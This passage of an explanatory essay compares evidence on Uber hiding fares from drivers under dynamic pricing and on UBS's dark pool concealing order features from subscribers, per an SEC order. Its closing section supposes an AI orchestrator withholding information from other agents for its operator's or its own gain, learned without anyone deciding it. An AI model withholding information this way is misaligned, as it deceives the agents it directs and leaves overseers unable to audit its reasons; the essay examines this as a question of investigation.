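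The effects also differed between drivers. Of the 114 drivers with data for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay in this group fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across the whole sample, but their printed figures show a smaller one. The two pairs of figures may treat inflation differently.

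They also argue that drivers could no longer predict their pay from experience. When they trained a statistical model on trips from 2022, it predicted pay in 2023 far less accurately than guessing the average would have. But their model trained on trips from 2019 accounted for 83 percent of the variation in pay in 2024, which makes the claim of a lasting loss of predictability less convincing than the findings on pay and Uber's share.

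### Uber's reply and what drivers see now

Uber rejected the study. In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, the company says it doesn't recognise the figures and that some of the claims are "totally false". It says that its average weekly share has been stable for several years, that all drivers see their potential earnings before accepting a trip, and that they get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes Uber as offering drivers "full transparency over the trips they accept".

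Binns and colleagues report that Uber began showing drivers a weekly average of its share around the end of 2024, but still not its share of each trip. Uber also calculates the average differently, subtracting passenger discounts and third-party fees. A weekly figure lets drivers check Uber's claim about its average, but it can't show them that Uber takes more from expensive trips.

A Colorado law requires platforms to disclose the fare, distance and direction before a driver accepts a ride. In France, Uber tells drivers their pay before they accept but calculates it separately from the passenger's price, according to Entrevue's *Uber : sur une course facturée 30 euros, combien reste réellement au chauffeur ?*. The magazine describes a September 2026 report by the European Trade Union Confederation and Worker Info Exchange that found shares as high as 45 percent in some cases. Uber disputes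 these findings too.

### What the drivers' data left out

The drivers' files don't show Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing, because from February 2022 to February 2023 the fare field no longer recorded what the passenger had paid. The researchers could therefore compare the new system only with the fixed commission of a year earlier. Outside audits like this depend on data fields that the company can redefine at any time, whether or not it intends to obstruct anyone.

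The sample is also small and self-selected. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and those who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had problems with the company. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting time, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too.

Other outside data, from even fewer drivers, also show Uber keeping a substantial share of fares. For *FairFare* (2025), Dana Calacci and colleagues collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 US drivers and found an average share of 30 percent between 2017 and 2024. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) describes six test trips by a driver in Portland, Oregon, on which Uber received 46 percent of the fares. In the US, part of Uber's share goes towards commercial insurance,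 so a larger share doesn't always mean a larger profit.

None of these datasets shows why Uber hides the fare. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. Personalising offers in this way could mean sending long trips to drivers who like them, or finding the lowest pay each driver will accept.

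Uber stopped showing fares when its new pricing changed its incentives, much as a payment-switch test would. While Uber took a fixed percentage, it earned more from a trip whenever the driver did, and a driver who knew her pay could work out the fare. Once Uber could vary its share, it could gain by paying the driver less out of the same fare. The timing is suggestive because a self-interested controller would do the same, but Uber changed its prices and pay rules at the same time, so this isn't a clean test of its motive.

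It is no easier to judge whether drivers accept the policy. They can refuse any trip or leave the platform, and thousands stay. But one driver told the researchers that they had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Another said that when he complained about Uber's cut, the company replied that he had seen the price and taken the trip.

### The UBS dark pool

A dark pool is a private trading venue that doesn't display its customers' orders. Dark pools usually hide orders because a large order can move the price against the trader who places it. If others learn that a pension fund wants to buy a million shares, they can buy first and charge the fund more. Hiding orders can therefore serve traders as a group, as long as the operator protects everyone's orders and matches them by its announced rules.

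UBS Securities, the Swiss bank's US brokerage, ran the country's largest dark pool by value traded in the second quarter of 2014. In a 2015 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that UBS had broken the law in several ways while running the pool between 2008 and 2012. The order describes two features that UBS disclosed to some subscribers but not to others.

The first, PrimaryPegPlus, let a subscriber jump the queue. The pool generally ranked orders by price, then by time of arrival. For shares that cost a dollar or more, US rules forbid trading venues to accept orders priced in fractions of a cent, so that nobody can get ahead by offering a trivial amount more. PrimaryPegPlus let subscribers do that. When the best bid in the national market was $50.00 and the best offer was $50.02, a subscriber could bid $50.002 and move ahead of everyone waiting at $50.00. On 1,000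 shares, the subscriber paid the seller $2 more, and the buyers at $50.00 lost their place.

UBS began pitching the feature more than three months before its launch in June 2010, almost exclusively to market makers and high-frequency traders. Market makers offer to buy and sell a share at prices they quote, and high-frequency traders use fast computers to make large numbers of trades. About eight of the roughly 35 firms that already subscribed at the launch never heard about the feature from UBS, and several others heard only months later. In March 2011, UBS sent one high-frequency firm a spreadsheet showing which of the firm's trades had been against retail orders, which subscribers couldn't easily find out themselves. The employee who suggested sending it knew that the firm wanted to trade with more retail orders.

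From March 2010, the second feature, the natural-only crossing restriction, let clients who paid to use UBS's trading algorithms avoid trading with subscribers that UBS had labelled "non-natural", mostly market makers and high-frequency firms. UBS wanted to shield the algorithm clients, who typically paid more per share. This resembles the usual justification for a dark pool, but UBS offered the protection only to some clients and hid it from many others. Some of the labelled firms didn't know that millions of orders in the pool were closed to them, and other subscribers didn't know about a protection they might have wanted.

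Both features contradicted what UBS had announced.

| What UBS announced | Where | What its system did |
|---|---|---|
| The pool accepts only orders priced in whole cents | A confidential filing with the SEC | It accepted hundreds of millions of orders priced in fractions of a cent |
| Priority depends on price, then time | The rules it gave to many subscribers | It also blocked some trades because of who had placed the order |
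| Subscribers can trade with orders from UBS's algorithms | The same rules | It barred "non-natural" subscribers from trading with a large part of them |

### How investigators established what UBS had done

Subscribers would have had difficulty detecting any of this from their own records. A "non-natural" firm whose order failed to trade could assume that nobody had wanted to take the other side. A completed trade at $50.002 didn't prove that an order was unlawful, because US rules allow some trades at fractions of a cent if the underlying orders are lawful. An SEC examination team identified PrimaryPegPlus and raised concerns about it, and UBS withdrew the feature in March 2011.

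The SEC could compare the filing and the subscriber rules with what the system had done, and read what employees had written about disclosure. In May 2010, one employee suggested making sure all clients knew about PrimaryPegPlus. The head of the pool replied that he would rather not push it hard to all subscribers until he had seen the results with two high-frequency firms. That July, an employee deleted the description of the feature from instructions for a potential subscriber, partly because of an earlier business dispute. In September, an employee proposed telling a high-frequency firm that UBS had labelled it "non-natural", and a colleague refused because it "raises too many questions".

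These messages helped separate deliberate choices from mistakes. Tens of millions of the unlawful orders came from software faults, most of them from a single coding error that UBS fixed within weeks of discovering it. An auditor who compared only the announced rule with the order data would have seen the same kind of violation from that error as from PrimaryPegPlus. UBS was slower to deal with another fault because employees who knew about it chose to wait for a replacement system, which took months longer than they had expected.

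Even the SEC's record was incomplete, because UBS had failed to keep some of its order data for two periods, including August to November 2010, when the crossing restriction was in use. The missing data included whether an order had used the restriction, which is needed to count the blocked trades. The pool also protected its subscribers' confidential information poorly. Until August 2012, 103 UBS employees who neither ran the pool nor monitored its compliance could see its live orders. The SEC's order doesn't accuse them of trading on that information.

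UBS agreed to pay roughly $14.5 million, consisting of a $12 million penalty, about $2.24 million in surrendered gains and about $236,000 in interest. The SEC also censured UBS and ordered it to stop the violations. The SEC's enforcement director said in a press release that the pool "did not operate as advertised". UBS settled without admitting or denying the findings, and said it had fixed the problems in mid-2012, according to Swissinfo's *SEC Pokes Hole in Argument It's Too Slow*.

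The order describes the violations as willful. Under US securities law, this means only that UBS knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule or meant to harm anyone. The order doesn't estimate how much the uninformed subscribers lost. The $2.24 million is the amount of gains UBS had to give up, and its customers may have lost more or less than that.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

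Neither case provides evidence of both the platform's reasons and the effects on the people who lacked the information. The drivers' data measure only the effects, and the SEC's order gives only some of the reasons.

| Question | Drivers' data on Uber | SEC order on UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained and who lost? | Estimates of pay and Uber's share for 258 volunteers | Identifies the favoured groups, with no estimate of others' losses |
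| Did the platform follow its announced policy? | Can't tell, because Uber doesn't publish its full pricing formula | No, on several points |
| Why did it withhold information? | Unknown | Employees' messages explain some of the decisions |
| What else could explain the findings? | More drivers, changes in demand, an unusual sample | Software faults, for some of the unlawful orders |

UBS comes closer to manipulative restriction as defined at the start. It hid the features from subscribers whom it expected to object or ask questions, gave them false or misleading rules, and favoured clients who brought it business. However, the evidence does not show that the uninformed subscribers were worse off overall. Records of how often each subscriber's orders traded, and at what price, could have shown this, much as records broken down by agent can expose favouritism.

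The Uber case remains undecided. Drivers know that Uber hides the fare, but not why. Their pay fell, mostly because they waited longer, and the study can't show that hiding the fare contributed. An investigator with access to Uber's internal records could look for tests in which some drivers saw the fare and others didn't, and for managers' predictions about acceptance rates, drivers' pay and Uber's share. If managers expected hiding the fare to make drivers accept worse pay, that would be strong evidence of manipulation. Records showing that hiding the fare got more passengers a ride without lowering drivers' earnings would strengthen Uber's defense.

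Internal records have their own weaknesses. One employee's message may not reflect the company's reasons, and staff who expect an investigation may write with it in mind. The regulator chooses which facts to include in a settlement, and no court tested the SEC's findings. Settlements also come late. The SEC published its order almost five years after UBS introduced the crossing restriction, whereas drivers can request their data at any time.

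### AI orchestrators

Neither case involves an AI model that directs other AI agents. It has not been established whether any such orchestrator in commercial use has withheld information from other agents for its operator's gain or its own. The OECD's *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025) classifies Uber's pricing system as an AI incident, on the grounds that it directly raised fares and lowered drivers' earnings without their knowledge. This goes further than Binns and colleagues, who say they can't isolate the effect on pay. The "AI incident" label is also broad, and here it covers a program that sets prices for people, not one that decides what other AI agents may see.

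Investigators would probably find it harder to establish why an AI orchestrator withheld information than why UBS did. At UBS, people discussed which customers to tell, and the SEC could read their messages. An orchestrator's operator may have no such messages, because a trained system can learn to withhold information without anyone deciding that it should.
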